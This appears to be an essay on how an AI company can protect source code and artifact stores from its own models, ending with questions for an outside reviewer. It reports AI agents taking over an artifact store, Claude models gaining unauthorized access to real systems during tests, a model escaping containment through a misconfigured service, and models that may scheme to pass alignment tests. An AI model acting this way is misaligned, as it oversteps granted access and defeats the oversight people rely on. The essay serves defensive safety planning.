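Limited capability gives protection whatever the model's motives are, because a model that can't hide its changes from competent reviewers can't keep a secret foothold for long. Capability is also easier to measure than intentions. But the protection disappears as models improve, and a company may not notice when this happens. OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound because better tools or instructions might reveal more. One of its risk tiers describes models that can insert hidden flaws that "survive expert review". A company with such a model could no longer rely on limited capability to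 protect its source code. The argument is already weak for artifact stores, because the agents in July had enough skill to take over the store, though they made little effort to stay hidden.

Alignment training can protect routes that no engineer thought to close. It also helps when a coding agent needs permission to change important code, which is when access controls help least. Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, support this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security but also on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence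 of the misconfiguration". The company later walked this back.

The main objection is that nobody can verify alignment well enough to depend on it. OpenAI had to pause internal access to a long-running model after finding new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. A scheming model would have an incentive to pass alignment tests, and Cotra adds that good results may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

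Infrastructure security is easier to check than a model's motives. A run with no package store can't leave anything in one, whatever the model's motives or abilities. The same measures also help against human intruders and honest mistakes, so they are useful even if the models turn out to be trustworthy. But the barriers are software, and models are getting better at finding flaws in software. On September 20, after two months of work on containment, one misconfigured service let a model out.

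OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It considers this crucial for safeguards to keep up with capabilities. However, the infrastructure would then depend on the alignment of the models that maintain it, which would remove much of the reason for preferring it.

For now, a company should rely mainly on infrastructure security to protect artifact stores. Most test runs don't need to write to a shared store, so removing their write access causes little disruption and makes the safety case much simpler. Coding agents do have to write, so for them the company has to rely more on alignment training and human review. The model's limited capability is a good additional reason for confidence, provided the company decides in advance which test result would make it stop relying on that reason.

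### Questions for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer should be able to answer these questions from a company's documents:

1. Which people, agents and machine accounts can write to each build system, artifact store and checkpoint folder? The answer should come from the live systems, not from a policy.
2. Which programs that train, serve or monitor models failed a digest or provenance check, and who allowed them to run anyway?
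3. How much model activity did the company monitor last month, and how many planted violations did it miss?
4. How long did it take to stop the slowest planted violation, counting from the harmful action itself?
5. When did the company last practise replacing all the credentials for a store, and did anyone try the old ones afterwards?
6. Which models trained or took tests while they could reach a compromised store, and what has the company used their outputs for since?
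7. Which models helped to write or review the safeguards, and are any of them also the models that the safeguards have to contain?
8. Who wrote the dissent report, and what did the company change because of it?
9. What new capability or security flaw would invalidate the safety case, and who can then stop the runs?
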